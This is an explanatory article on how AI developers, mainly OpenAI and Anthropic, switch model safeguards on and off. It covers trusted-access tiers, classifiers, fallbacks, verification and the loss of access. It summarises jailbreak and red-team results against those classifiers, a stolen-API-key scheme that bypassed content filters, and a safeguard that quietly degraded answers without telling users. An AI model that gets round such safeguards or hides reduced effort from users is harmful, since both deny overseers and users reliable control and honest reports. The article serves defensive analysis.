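# Who controls the off switch for modular safety constraints in deployed AI models

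## What does it mean to switch off a model's safeguards?

A deployed AI model is usually one part of a larger system. The model's core is its weights, the numbers set during training that it uses to turn a request into an answer. Companies build safeguards into and around the weights to stop, limit or detect harmful use or behaviour. Some safeguards are in the weights, and only more training can change them. Others, called modular safety constraints, are separate parts that an engineer or administrator can change or remove without retraining the main model. They allow the same model to run under tight restrictions for one customer and loose ones for another.

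Developers use several safeguards at once because each one sometimes fails. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls this approach "defense in depth" in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, lists three layers in *Path to Astra* (2026): refusals learned in training, separate classifiers that run around the model, and later detection of misuse. Much of what both companies have published about removing safeguards concerns cybersecurity, where the same skill can be used to repair software or break into it.

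### The parts and how each comes off

Whoever holds a copy of a model's weights decides which safeguards surround them. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on their own servers or with a cloud host, a company that serves another developer's model from its own infrastructure. Customers send requests and get answers without getting a copy of the weights. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI also encrypts the saved copies of GPT-6 Astra, the first of its models whose hacking ability it rates "Critical". The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, gives up this control.

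A trained refusal is a model's learned tendency to decline certain requests. It has no switch because it is spread through the weights. Removing it takes fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, and only someone with access to the weights can do that or offer it as a service. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) gives figures that separate the effect of trained refusals from that of classifiers. Daybreak is OpenAI's suite of cybersecurity products, including a trusted access programme that relaxes safeguards for users whose identity or purpose the company has checked. OpenAI measured how often its models complied with requests for advanced hacking help, such as building chains of exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, complied with 1.5% of them with every safeguard on and 2.0% in the Daybreak Blue tier, which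 removes the classifiers. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that OpenAI had trained further, complied with 95.0%.

Removing the classifiers changed almost nothing on those requests, because the model itself still declined them. But the test covers only the most aggressive security work, and OpenAI says the classifiers do interfere with legitimate defence. OpenAI also trained the Cyber version to be more skilled, so refusals may not account for the whole gap. Customers cannot take the further step themselves on the Daybreak Blue model, because OpenAI does not offer fine-tuning on it.

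OpenAI explains in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it trained Astra with an adjustable refusal boundary, so that the model declines a wider range of requests from users flagged as high risk. The behaviour is in the weights, but a signal from outside the model selects it. OpenAI describes this only as a way to tighten refusals.

The system prompt is a set of written instructions that the model receives before the user's messages. A deployer, the organisation that uses the model in its own work or product, might tell the model to discuss only billing. Whoever writes the prompt can delete that line, usually without asking the model developer. The instruction also works only to the extent that the model obeys it. In OpenAI's tests of users trying to override higher-priority instructions, Astra followed the higher-priority instructions 99.99% of the time. This resistance to users doesn't prevent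 a deployer from rewriting the prompt.

A safety classifier is a separate AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it judges harmful. When a classifier flags a request, the system may refuse it or use a fallback, which hands the request to a less capable model. Classifiers are the easiest safeguard to detach, often just by choosing a different model name. Anthropic sells the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5, which has classifiers and is for general use, and as Claude Mythos 5, which has some of those classifiers lifted and is for vetted organisations. Approved OpenAI customers can use GPT-5.6 Sol under a second name, *Daybreak Blue*, with safeguards set for defensive work. For newer models, OpenAI uses a setting in each request instead. In all these cases, the developer runs the classifier and decides which accounts may go without it.

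Microsoft uses classification models to check requests and answers on its Azure cloud for hate, violence and other harmful content. All customers can adjust the filters' thresholds, but they need Microsoft's approval to turn the filters partly or fully off. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, a request also goes through unfiltered when the filtering system is down or too slow, even if nobody has turned it off. The reply then includes an error message that the customer's software has to check for.

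Account rules are the conditions attached to a login or contract that set who may use the model, for what, and on whose behalf. The provider writes them and can waive them. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, its trusted access scheme for security work, an approved company may use the relaxed model on its own systems but needs separate approval to use it for clients. A contract term like this may have no technical barrier behind it, but the penalty for breaking it is removal from the programme.

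Monitoring after the fact means searching stored requests and answers for misuse. It includes cross-session monitoring, an automated review of many requests together that can find patterns no single request shows. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days for this purpose. A provider switches this safeguard off by agreeing to zero data retention, which means it does not store prompts and answers after processing them. Providers generally decide this separately from relaxing the filters, and they commonly relax filters while continuing to monitor. Microsoft has one form for modifying filters and another for modifying abuse monitoring, and OpenAI tells Daybreak customers that their approval does not include zero data retention.

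### One request, five routes

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) uses the request "find vulnerabilities in my code" to show why intent is hard to read. The request could come before a repair or a break-in, and the model has no sure way to know who owns the code. This ambiguity has hurt defenders, many of whom were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models by August, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

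On a public service, the full set of safeguards applies to the request. Anthropic lists finding vulnerabilities as one of the ambiguous requests that Fable 5's classifiers block, and it deliberately sets the classifiers to catch some requests that are probably harmless. The classifiers also check files and search results, so something in the code could trigger a block even if the employee's message would not. When the classifiers block a request in Anthropic's apps, a less capable Claude model answers instead, and the app notifies the user of the switch.

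According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a user can turn off automatic switching between models, but the classifier stays on. A blocked request then pauses the conversation. Customers who connect their own software to the model get no fallback unless they set one up.

How strictly a provider treats this request can also change. In an October 2026 version of its programme page, Anthropic said that all users could use its general models to find vulnerabilities in their own source code. A later version omits this statement and lists code review, patching known issues and sorting security alerts. Neither version guarantees that a given model will answer a given request, and Fable 5's classifiers are stricter than those on Anthropic's less capable models.

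The company might get its scan without direct access to a less restricted model. Since August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Security product has used Mythos 5 to scan business customers' code. The product limits what customers can ask for and receive. They get a list of findings with severity ratings and suggested fixes, but cannot give the model other instructions. Anthropic argues in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users can steer a model directly.

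OpenAI's approval of an organisation does not by itself change the safeguards on a request. An administrator at the organisation must also enable the programme for particular people or projects, and the employee must then turn it on for the request. The switch in OpenAI's coding app is off by default. If any of these steps is missing, the standard safeguards apply. They also apply if the employee picks GPT-6.2 Astra and the organisation has only Daybreak Blue, because that model requires the higher tier, Daybreak Red. Even when every setting is right, the model may refuse, and some other safeguards remain in place.

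Relaxing a cloud deployment's filter may not affect this request for vulnerabilities. Microsoft's filter covers hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm, attempts to manipulate the model, copyrighted material and a few other risks, but it has no category for cybersecurity, so an administrator who turned down violence detection would not change how the request is handled. The filter would block the request only if it misclassified it, for example as an attempt to manipulate the model. The model's trained refusals could still block it.

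The safeguards that do apply to hacking may belong to the model developer, even when another company hosts the model. A customer who runs Claude through Microsoft's cloud turns on relaxed cyber safeguards in Anthropic's portal. OpenAI has offered its reduced-safeguard configurations on Amazon's Bedrock service since August 2026, as it announced in *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026). It gives these configurations their own model names. The cloud host's filter can therefore be off while the developer's is still on.

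If the company downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines, no outside provider can monitor the traffic or suspend the account. The model keeps its trained refusals, but the company can weaken them by fine-tuning or choose a different model. Any classifiers or logs are ones the company installed itself. In February 2026 OpenAI already expected that many models with strong cyber skills would be widely available, including open-weight ones. A block on a public service only keeps the request from that service's model, and the company may be able to take the same request elsewhere.

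### Permission, jailbreaks and shutdowns

A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets past a safeguard without permission to remove it. The answer may be the same as the one a vetted user receives. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found prompts that led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Fable 5's classifiers were running but failed to stop this. An approved Mythos 5 user could have asked for the same kind of work openly.

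A provider can withdraw a permission by changing one account, but it has to change the safeguard for everybody to close a jailbreak. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic judged the jailbreak minor, partly because several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic was assessing its own product, although US government researchers who tested both the old and new safeguards agreed that they were very strong.

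Switching off a safeguard leaves the model running and lets it do more, whereas switching off the model stops harmless and harmful work alike. For example, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users on 12 June 2026, because a US government order barred foreign nationals from using them and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

A safeguard can also halt a single task. OpenAI runs a monitor on Astra that checks for unauthorised actions. In ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding app, it may pause the task for the user to review the action. For customers who connect through their own software, the task stops. A user who lets a paused task continue overrides the monitor once but leaves it on.

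### Who holds the switch

Trusted access programmes borrow older ideas from computer security for deciding who may change a sensitive setting. Authentication means checking that a person or program is who it claims to be. OpenAI, for instance, has required individual Daybreak accounts to use hardware security keys since September 2026. Authorisation means deciding what that person or program may do once identified, so an employee can log in correctly and still have no right to use the relaxed model.

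Least privilege means giving each person only the access their work requires. Anthropic advises customers to reserve its most permissive tier for the small group whose work the lower tiers still block, and to give most other staff no special access.

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that no one person can complete it alone. Anthropic approves the customer, and on most products the customer's administrator then has to turn on the access. This divides the task between the two companies, but at the customer's company the same administrator can both apply for access and later turn it on, unless the customer makes its own rule against it.

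An audit log is a protected record of who did what, including who changed a setting or read stored data. A log may cover only one of those acts. Anthropic says it logs all human access to the traffic it retains from Mythos-class models. Such a log would show which employee read a customer's request, but not, by itself, which administrator had relaxed the safeguards before the customer sent it.

Four questions apply to any arrangement for removing a safeguard:

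1. Who can change it? This is about technical means, whatever the contract permits. With a vetted account it takes both the provider and the customer's administrator. With a downloaded model it takes anyone who has a copy and the skill to alter it.
2. Who approves the change? Microsoft must agree before a customer turns its filters off, but a deployer can usually rewrite a system prompt without asking anyone.
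3. What goes on record? Useful records cover the change itself, the reason for it and what the model did afterwards, and different companies may hold each of them.
4. Who answers for harm? OpenAI makes approved customers responsible for keeping their use within the approved scope. That settles what the customer owes OpenAI. It does not settle what either of them owes to an outsider whose systems someone attacks with the model's help.

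## How can one model be sold with its safeguards on and off?

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one set of model weights as two products at the same price. Claude Fable 5 is for the general public. Claude Mythos 5, which has some of the classifiers lifted, is for a small group of security teams and infrastructure companies.

In April the company gave its previous model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview, only to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders of critical software. It said a wider release would have to wait for stronger safeguards. Mythos 5 does slightly better than Preview on most hacking tests, so the public release two months later depended on the new classifiers.

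### What the classifiers look for

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, the cybersecurity safeguard works in two stages. A probe, a small detector that reads the numerical activity inside Claude, screens all traffic. It passes anything suspicious to a separate language model trained to recognise misuse, and the system combines the two results to decide whether to block. Anthropic trained this second model on examples of harmful exchanges and on attacks that its automated testers generated. It gave most weight to long tasks in which Claude uses tools, because these make large-scale abuse possible.

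The cyber classifiers cover writing exploits and other stages of an attack, such as scouting a network and moving between machines. Anthropic ran them on ExploitBench, a test in which a model builds exploits for known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, on average after 27 turns. A flag can therefore come well into a task, once the steps together show something that the opening request did not.

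Anthropic's earlier biology and chemistry classifiers blocked only a narrow set of questions about weapons. The company widened them because it worried about well-funded attackers and its models could now plan real laboratory work. In one test, models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus shell used to deliver gene therapies. Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models without any training for the task. The same skill could help somebody design a dangerous virus, so Fable 5 launched with most biology and chemistry requests blocked.

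Another classifier looks for distillation, which means collecting a model's answers on a large scale to train a competing model. Distillation is indirectly dangerous because the copy could have much of the original's ability without its safeguards.

Another safeguard, against help with building frontier AI models, at first worked without the user's knowledge. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quoted the original system card the day after the launch. According to the card, the system would make Fable 5 less effective, for example by altering the prompt or the model's internal activity, instead of handing the request to another model. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. On 11 June it changed the safeguard to a visible fallback like the others. Visibility matters because users cannot report a mistake or ask for an exemption if they do not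 know that a safeguard has acted.

### What the fallback withholds

At launch, Claude Opus 4.8 took over blocked requests in Anthropic's apps, with a notice to the user. Customers who connect their own software and have not set up a fallback instead receive a code identifying the category of the problem. Anthropic argues that an answer from a capable older model is far better for the user than a refusal.

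The fallback also limits a blocked user to roughly what Opus 4.8 can do. How much capability this withholds depends on the task. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 produced a complete working exploit in 88.4% of trials on a set of Firefox flaws, against 8.8% for Opus 4.8. The gap was much smaller on CyberGym, where a model has to reproduce a known vulnerability from a description, with Mythos 5 scoring 83.8% and Opus 4.8 scoring 78.1%. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reported that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests, which is fair for exploit writing but too strong for reproducing known flaws. For those tasks, much of the remaining protection has to come from Opus 4.8's own cyber safeguards.

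### Each classifier comes off separately

Glasswing partners received Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted. In the same announcement, Anthropic said it was planning a programme for biomedical researchers that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones. A vaccine researcher in that programme who asked for an exploit would still get a response from Opus 4.8, like any member of the public.

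This applies the principle of least privilege to subjects, because a company that defends power grids doesn't need help with virology. It also means that "Mythos" can refer to more than one configuration, so a customer who knows only the product's name can't tell which classifiers are off. Anthropic described the planned biology version in one place as Fable 5 with safeguards removed and in another as Mythos 5.

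### The safety margin and its cost

Anthropic pictures requests along a line from clearly harmless to clearly harmful, with the classifier blocking everything past a certain boundary. It sets the boundary on the harmless side of the point where requests become ambiguous, so the classifier also blocks requests that are probably fine but have a small chance of being harmful. Anthropic calls this additional range of blocked requests the safety margin, and says in its account of the Fable 5 safeguards that the margin was much larger than at any earlier launch.

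The margin reduces the number of harmful requests that are allowed by mistake. It also limits what attackers gain from weak jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behaviour, and if that behaviour lies within the margin, it is probably harmless. Anthropic put the Amazon researchers' jailbreak, which led it to add another classifier in June, in this minor class. The most serious kind is a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks most or all of the tasks a classifier should block.

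A hypothetical example shows why the margin annoys so many people. Suppose a service receives one million requests, of which 0.1% are harmful, and its classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests but wrongly blocks 2% of the harmless ones.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful requests | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Harmless requests | 19,980 | 979,020 | 999,000 |

The classifier makes about 20 wrong blocks for every correct one, although both of its error rates are low. Harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so even a small percentage of them is a large number. If the company raised the catch rate to 99.9%, and this increased the share of harmless requests blocked from 2% to 3%, the classifier would stop nine more harmful requests and 9,990 more harmless ones per million requests. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage one missed request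 can do, and it could well be worthwhile for requests for a biological weapon recipe.

Wrong blocks also fall unevenly across users. Suppose that security staff send 20,000 of the million requests and receive half of the wrong blocks. They would have 9,990 requests wrongly blocked, about half of their total, while almost everybody else would hardly notice the classifier. Exempting security staff removes their wrong blocks without changing what the classifier blocks for everyone else. But it also lets through any harmful request they send, so a provider wants to vet them first.

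Anthropic has not published the two error rates for real traffic. It reported at launch that fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure comes from early data and counts correct and mistaken blocks together. It also averages over all users, including the many who never raise these subjects, so it is a poor guide to how often specialists are blocked. Rob T. Lee, the chief AI officer of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told the trade publication CSO that Fable 5 rerouted his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics. Dianne Penn, one of Anthropic's heads of product management, had told Axios at launch that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" and that some legitimate work would go to Opus 4.8.

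### How well the classifiers resisted attack

According to the launch announcement, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty, a contest that pays people for finding flaws, and found no universal jailbreak. The system card shows that most of this testing was done on Opus 4.8, not Fable 5. Opus 4.8 was fitted with the same classifier as Fable 5 and a similar probe. Participants in this public contest made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic equates to roughly 1,000 hours of work, and found two jailbreaks, each of which worked on one of the simpler tasks. A private contest on Fable 5 drew 2,000 submissions and no successful jailbreak.

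Contestants had less freedom than real attackers would have, because they could not send requests automatically through Anthropic's developer interface or rewind a conversation after a block. Anthropic acknowledges both limits, and its internal test removed the second. In that test, a version of Opus 4.7 without trained refusals attacked each target model over as many as 400 turns, rewinding the conversation whenever a classifier stopped it. This attacker got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 5% for Fable 5. The comparison is good evidence that the new classifiers are stronger than the old ones, at least against this attacker and on tasks that Anthropic calls mostly simple.

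Skilled testers made more progress. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the launch version of the cyber safeguards. Within a few hours, its testers found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it through several steps of a malicious task, but they could not reliably get it to finish a long one. The institute was still testing when Anthropic released the model, and it warned against ranking Fable 5's safeguards against others by the time and effort its testers spent. A security firm, Trajectory Labs, found a method that made Opus 4.8 with Fable-like safeguards exploit a Firefox flaw, then needed five days to adapt the method to the launch settings.

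On long tasks, these results fit Anthropic's own standard. The company expects the classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", and hopes to detect the attackers and fix the weakness within that time. By this standard, a universal jailbreak would not by itself show that the design had failed, but criminals using a jailbreak at scale before Anthropic noticed would.

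### Moving the boundary without changing the model

Anthropic has since loosened the classifiers more than once. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the clearest account of how. The biology classifier had blocked almost every biology question, including those about laboratory results and school biology. Over several weeks, the company rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should block, asked experts to comment, produced new training examples from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. In tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Anthropic did not have to change Fable 5's own weights. By then, it had also replaced Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 as the fallback for biology.

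Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered the fallback, and Anthropic said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The looser safeguards helped patients, students and doctors, but researchers still needed an exemption.

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 followed on 31 August. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of its coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cyber safeguards. Part of that drop comes from a policy change. Fable 5.1 may look for vulnerabilities in software, which Fable 5's classifiers had blocked as ambiguous. Requests to write exploits, test a system by attacking it or scan compiled programs for flaws still go to an Opus model. Anthropic's figure combines the effects of the more permissive rule and a more accurate classifier, so it can't show how much each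 contributed.

The biology exemption planned in June also began with this release, as the Life Sciences Verification Program. It gives approved researchers Mythos 5.1 with looser biology limits and leaves every other safeguard in place.

Anthropic released the current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, and they keep the same structure. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as one underlying model, with strong cyber and biology safeguards on Fable and access to Mythos through two verification programmes.

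Because the weights are identical, differences in test scores show how much the safeguards reduce performance on legitimate work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 60.9%. On a test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2. The tests differ, so the smaller gap does not prove that the safeguards have become more precise. Both gaps are small compared with the difference in exploit writing between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, which suggests that the classifiers withhold little from most users and a good deal from attackers.

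### The dangerous model underneath

A critic can accept all of this evidence and still object that if safety depends on a layer the company can remove, the underlying model remains dangerous, and anyone who bypasses the layer has its full capability.

For cybersecurity, the test results largely support this description. Mythos 5 had the same training as Fable 5, including training to decline harmful requests, but it still wrote working exploits in most of the Firefox trials once the classifiers were off. Trained refusals are more effective in other areas. When Anthropic tested both versions on harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, the answers were harmless 97.09% of the time for Mythos 5 and 96.94% for Fable 5, a difference within the margin of error. Lifting the classifiers therefore opens up particular subjects in which the company has judged that training alone gives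 too little protection, without making Mythos 5 help with every request.

Anthropic answers the objection by pointing to its defence in depth. An attacker who uses the public service has to get past the trained refusals and the classifiers, then avoid detection when the company reviews the traffic it stores for 30 days. Each failed attempt takes time and may expose the account. For these attacks, the evidence from testers supports Anthropic's answer better on long tasks than on single questions. The UK institute's testers got answers to single questions within hours, but after about two more days of work they had only partial success on tasks with many steps.

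Someone who stole the weights could run the model without both Anthropic's classifiers and its monitoring. The trained refusals would remain, but a capable thief could weaken them with further training. Anthropic wrote in June that a sophisticated, well-funded state attacker who made a determined attempt could have a "significant chance" of reaching Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. The company had no evidence that such states were prioritizing the attempt. It judged the risk of catastrophe from new chemical or biological weapons to be low, though very uncertain and higher than for any of its earlier models.

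Withholding Fable 5 from the public would not have removed that danger, because the weights would have been on Anthropic's servers anyway. The public release added a different risk by letting far more people probe the classifiers. Anthropic weighed this risk against the benefits to users in other fields, who would otherwise have waited weeks or months for narrower safeguards.

Outsiders have had little chance to check the biological side of that judgement. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique of Anthropic's chemical and biological risk assessment, notes that the company gave outside evaluators a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to study other risks, such as those from autonomous behaviour. Anthropic disclosed no comparable independent assessment for chemical and biological weapons, and its own conclusion about them relied largely on subjective evidence.

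## How do users qualify for fewer restrictions, and lose them?

OpenAI and Anthropic relax safeguards for customers they have checked. Both companies rewrote their rules several times in 2026, often when a more capable model arrived. The rules determine which defenders can use the strongest models and how hard it is for an attacker to pass as one.

### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Individuals could pass an automated identity check to get fewer interruptions in security work, and a few invited organisations could get more permissive models. OpenAI still barred everyone from stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and testing systems destructively or without authorisation.

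In April OpenAI opened the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The highest tiers got GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to accept more security requests and to analyse compiled software without its source code. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI said it wanted to use objective criteria, such as identity checks, to decide who gets access, and to automate these decisions over time.

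The next version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, went first to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). An update in June scored 85.6% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities, compared with 81.8% for the ordinary GPT-5.5, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). Since the special model was only slightly better at that task, its main attraction was probably that it refused less often.

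OpenAI's present tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, date from August (TechRadar, *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*). GPT-6 Astra followed in September with tighter limits. The public could use it for defensive tasks such as secure code review but not to create exploits (Android Central, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*). OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

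In November OpenAI added another level for GPT-6 Cyber, which it offered to a small number of approved customers because of concerns that the model could greatly strengthen attacks in the wrong hands (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*). The table gives OpenAI's terms as of late November.

| Level | Who qualifies | What changes | Intended work |
|---|---|---|---|
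| Standard | Anyone who can use the model | Nothing | Threat modelling, secure code review, patching |
| Daybreak Blue | Adults who pass an identity check and have a paid plan and a hardware security key; organisations and governments that pass a review | Fewer refusals on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Sorting vulnerabilities, malware analysis, incident response, checking patches |
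| Daybreak Red | Approved businesses only | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Astra and the GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 models as well; access to GPT-5.6-Cyber | Advanced, authorised security assessments and controlled vulnerability research |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red businesses with a separate approval and a verified security set-up | Access to GPT-6 Cyber | Finding and confirming exploitable vulnerabilities, developing fixes |

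Some employees with only Blue access can also get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Astra if their employer has Red approval. Employees with the same access at a Blue-only company get the standard safeguards, so for this model the checks on the employer matter more than those on the employee.

Even after approval, OpenAI's systems may block a request, slow it, or send it to another model. Customers may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not share or resell their access.

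Tier approval does not include zero data retention. OpenAI warned in April that it might limit zero data retention for customers of its permissive models, especially those who use the models through another company's platform, where OpenAI can see less about the user and the purpose. A project with zero data retention must set up a system that OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing before it can use GPT-6 Cyber.

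### Anthropic's invitation list and application form

Anthropic began with a much shorter list. Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026) that the first members of Project Glasswing were a handpicked group of technology and cybersecurity companies, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia. Anthropic later told them they could generally disclose their membership and share their findings, tools and code.

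Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* reports that about 40 organisations were getting access to Mythos Preview when OpenAI announced its April expansion. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. But OpenAI was also selective, giving GPT-5.4-Cyber first to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

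Other Anthropic customers could apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which at first covered only Opus and Sonnet models and had a single level of access. Fintable, a firm approved in September, posted its approval email, Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026). The approval unblocked basic penetration testing (attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses) and similar work, but only for one account and the uses Fintable had described. Anthropic still blocked ransomware development, mass data theft and the servers that attackers use to control hacked machines.

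In October, Anthropic divided the programme into three tiers and added Mythos. It moved Glasswing members to the highest tier, Specialized Access, without requiring them to seek approval again for current models. The table compares the original Glasswing arrangement with Anthropic's terms as of early December.

| | Who can join | Main checks | Permitted work | Target time for review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
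| Project Glasswing | About 40 organisations at first | Anthropic's own selection | Defensive security | By invitation |
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Identity or business check, description of the work, declared security controls | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users each | The same, plus evidence of testing experience and stricter controls, including staff background checks | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Two weeks, currently longer |
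| Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users each | The same, plus proof of authority to test critical systems and a review with the US government | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | None |

Even Specialized Access users may not destroy data or devices on a large scale, knock services offline, cause physical damage, extort anyone or interfere in elections. Anthropic also prohibits any request with a stated malicious purpose. Some permitted work may still trigger a block, which approved users can report as a false positive.

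Anthropic once excluded organisations with zero data retention from the programme, according to the application form, *Cyber Use Case*. It now requires retention by default, but organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models may use the relaxed models without retention for internal work. Customers who run Claude through Google's Agent Platform join the same programme but must turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model they use.

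### What a check can prove

Identity is the easiest part to establish. Anthropic may ask an applicant for a passport or similar document and a live selfie, and it asks organisations for a legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, it prefers evidence it can check independently of the applicant, such as an entry in a public registry or a certifying body's website, and says a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. These checks can show that a person is real, that the employer exists and that the team has done security work before.

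They show much less about purpose, because the applicant describes it. A company with its own testers must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but it confirms this when it applies, before anyone has made the requests the rule is meant to govern. The organisation also vouches for many of the required security controls itself.

Suppose an approved tester asks a model to write an exploit for a particular server. The approval is good evidence that the tester works for a genuine testing firm, but it can't show whether the server belongs to a client, whether the client agreed to the test, or whether the tester is the person typing. According to *GPT‑6 Cyber* (2026), OpenAI trained its newest cyber model to stay within the scope that researchers set. This training could stop the model from attacking a second server outside that scope, but it would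 not reveal that the user had lied about the first.

In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, security practitioner Helton compares Anthropic's vetting with the "know your customer" rules for banks. A bank checks who its customers are, learns what their normal activity looks like and watches for anything unusual. It looks more closely at customers in high-risk categories. Helton objects that the Cyber Verification Program rejects commands that stand out because they look potentially malicious. Penetration testers run such commands as part of their normal work, so unusual activity is a poor sign of misuse.

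The bank comparison also supports OpenAI and Anthropic in continuing to monitor approved users. Banks keep watching transactions after they verify a customer, because an honest customer can turn dishonest or lose control of an account, and so can an approved user.

### Stolen logins and keys

A thief who takes over an approved account can do whatever the owner's tier allows without passing the checks the owner passed or using a jailbreak. The thief's requests may also look much like the owner's.

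In a civil case that became public in January 2025, Microsoft alleged that a group had stolen API keys from paying customers of its Azure OpenAI service. An API key is a secret code that a customer's software sends with each request to identify its account. According to Microsoft, the group used the keys and its own software to get around content safeguards, then sold access to others. Checking those customers' identities more carefully would not have helped, because the accounts belonged to genuine customers.

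OpenAI users without a hardware security key fall back to default access if they are individual members, according to *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models*, from the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for sign-in standards. The key protects against phishing because a fake site that captures a typed password cannot copy a secret that never leaves a physical device. OpenAI does not count passkeys saved on a phone or in a password manager as hardware keys, and existing members had until 1 October to comply.

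Software can't tap a physical key, so API keys need different protection. Anthropic requires its approved customers to replace their API keys at least every seven days, which limits how long a stolen key remains useful. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access customers may no longer use long-lived keys, and Anthropic recommends a system that gives software short-lived credentials instead. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI accepts requests only from approved internet addresses, so a thief would also need to send requests through the customer's network.

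These measures make theft harder but do little against an employee who misuses valid access or an intruder who already controls an employee's computer. They also create new ways for honest users to lose their accounts. An OpenAI user who has lost every sign-in method needs a saved recovery key and has to wait 48 hours to finish recovering the account. Without that key, the loss may be permanent, because OpenAI's support staff cannot bypass the security setting.

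### Losing access

An individual can lose access to Daybreak Blue by switching off the required account security, removing the last qualifying hardware key or moving to a plan that doesn't qualify. OpenAI sends a notice identifying the unmet requirement, but correcting the problem does not restore access automatically. The user may have to apply again, and approval is not guaranteed.

On Anthropic's developer console, a customer that exceeds its approved number of users loses relaxed access in every workspace until it is back within the limit. Every administrator counts towards the limit, even one who never uses the model for security work.

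In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's community forum, several individuals reported around 19 August that they had lost access to Daybreak Blue without any message. They said that they had changed nothing and that the application page had gone back to "Start verification". One had passed the checks eight days earlier, and another had used the programme for more than a month.

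OpenAI replied in the thread that a technical issue had ended access for a limited set of users. It said it had emailed them instructions to verify again. Some users who tried this reported that the system rejected them, and one could not start the process after three failed attempts. The user who had been a member for more than a month wrote that support staff confirmed the technical issue but could not restore the earlier approval or change the new result.

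OpenAI later gave a slightly different account on its help page, saying that it had corrected an issue in its verification process, removed access from the affected accounts and regarded this as its own error. This suggests that the faulty process may have approved people who did not qualify, which would explain some of the later refusals. Users in the thread suspected that the new process was broken too. Both could be true, and rejected researchers had no way to find out which applied to them.

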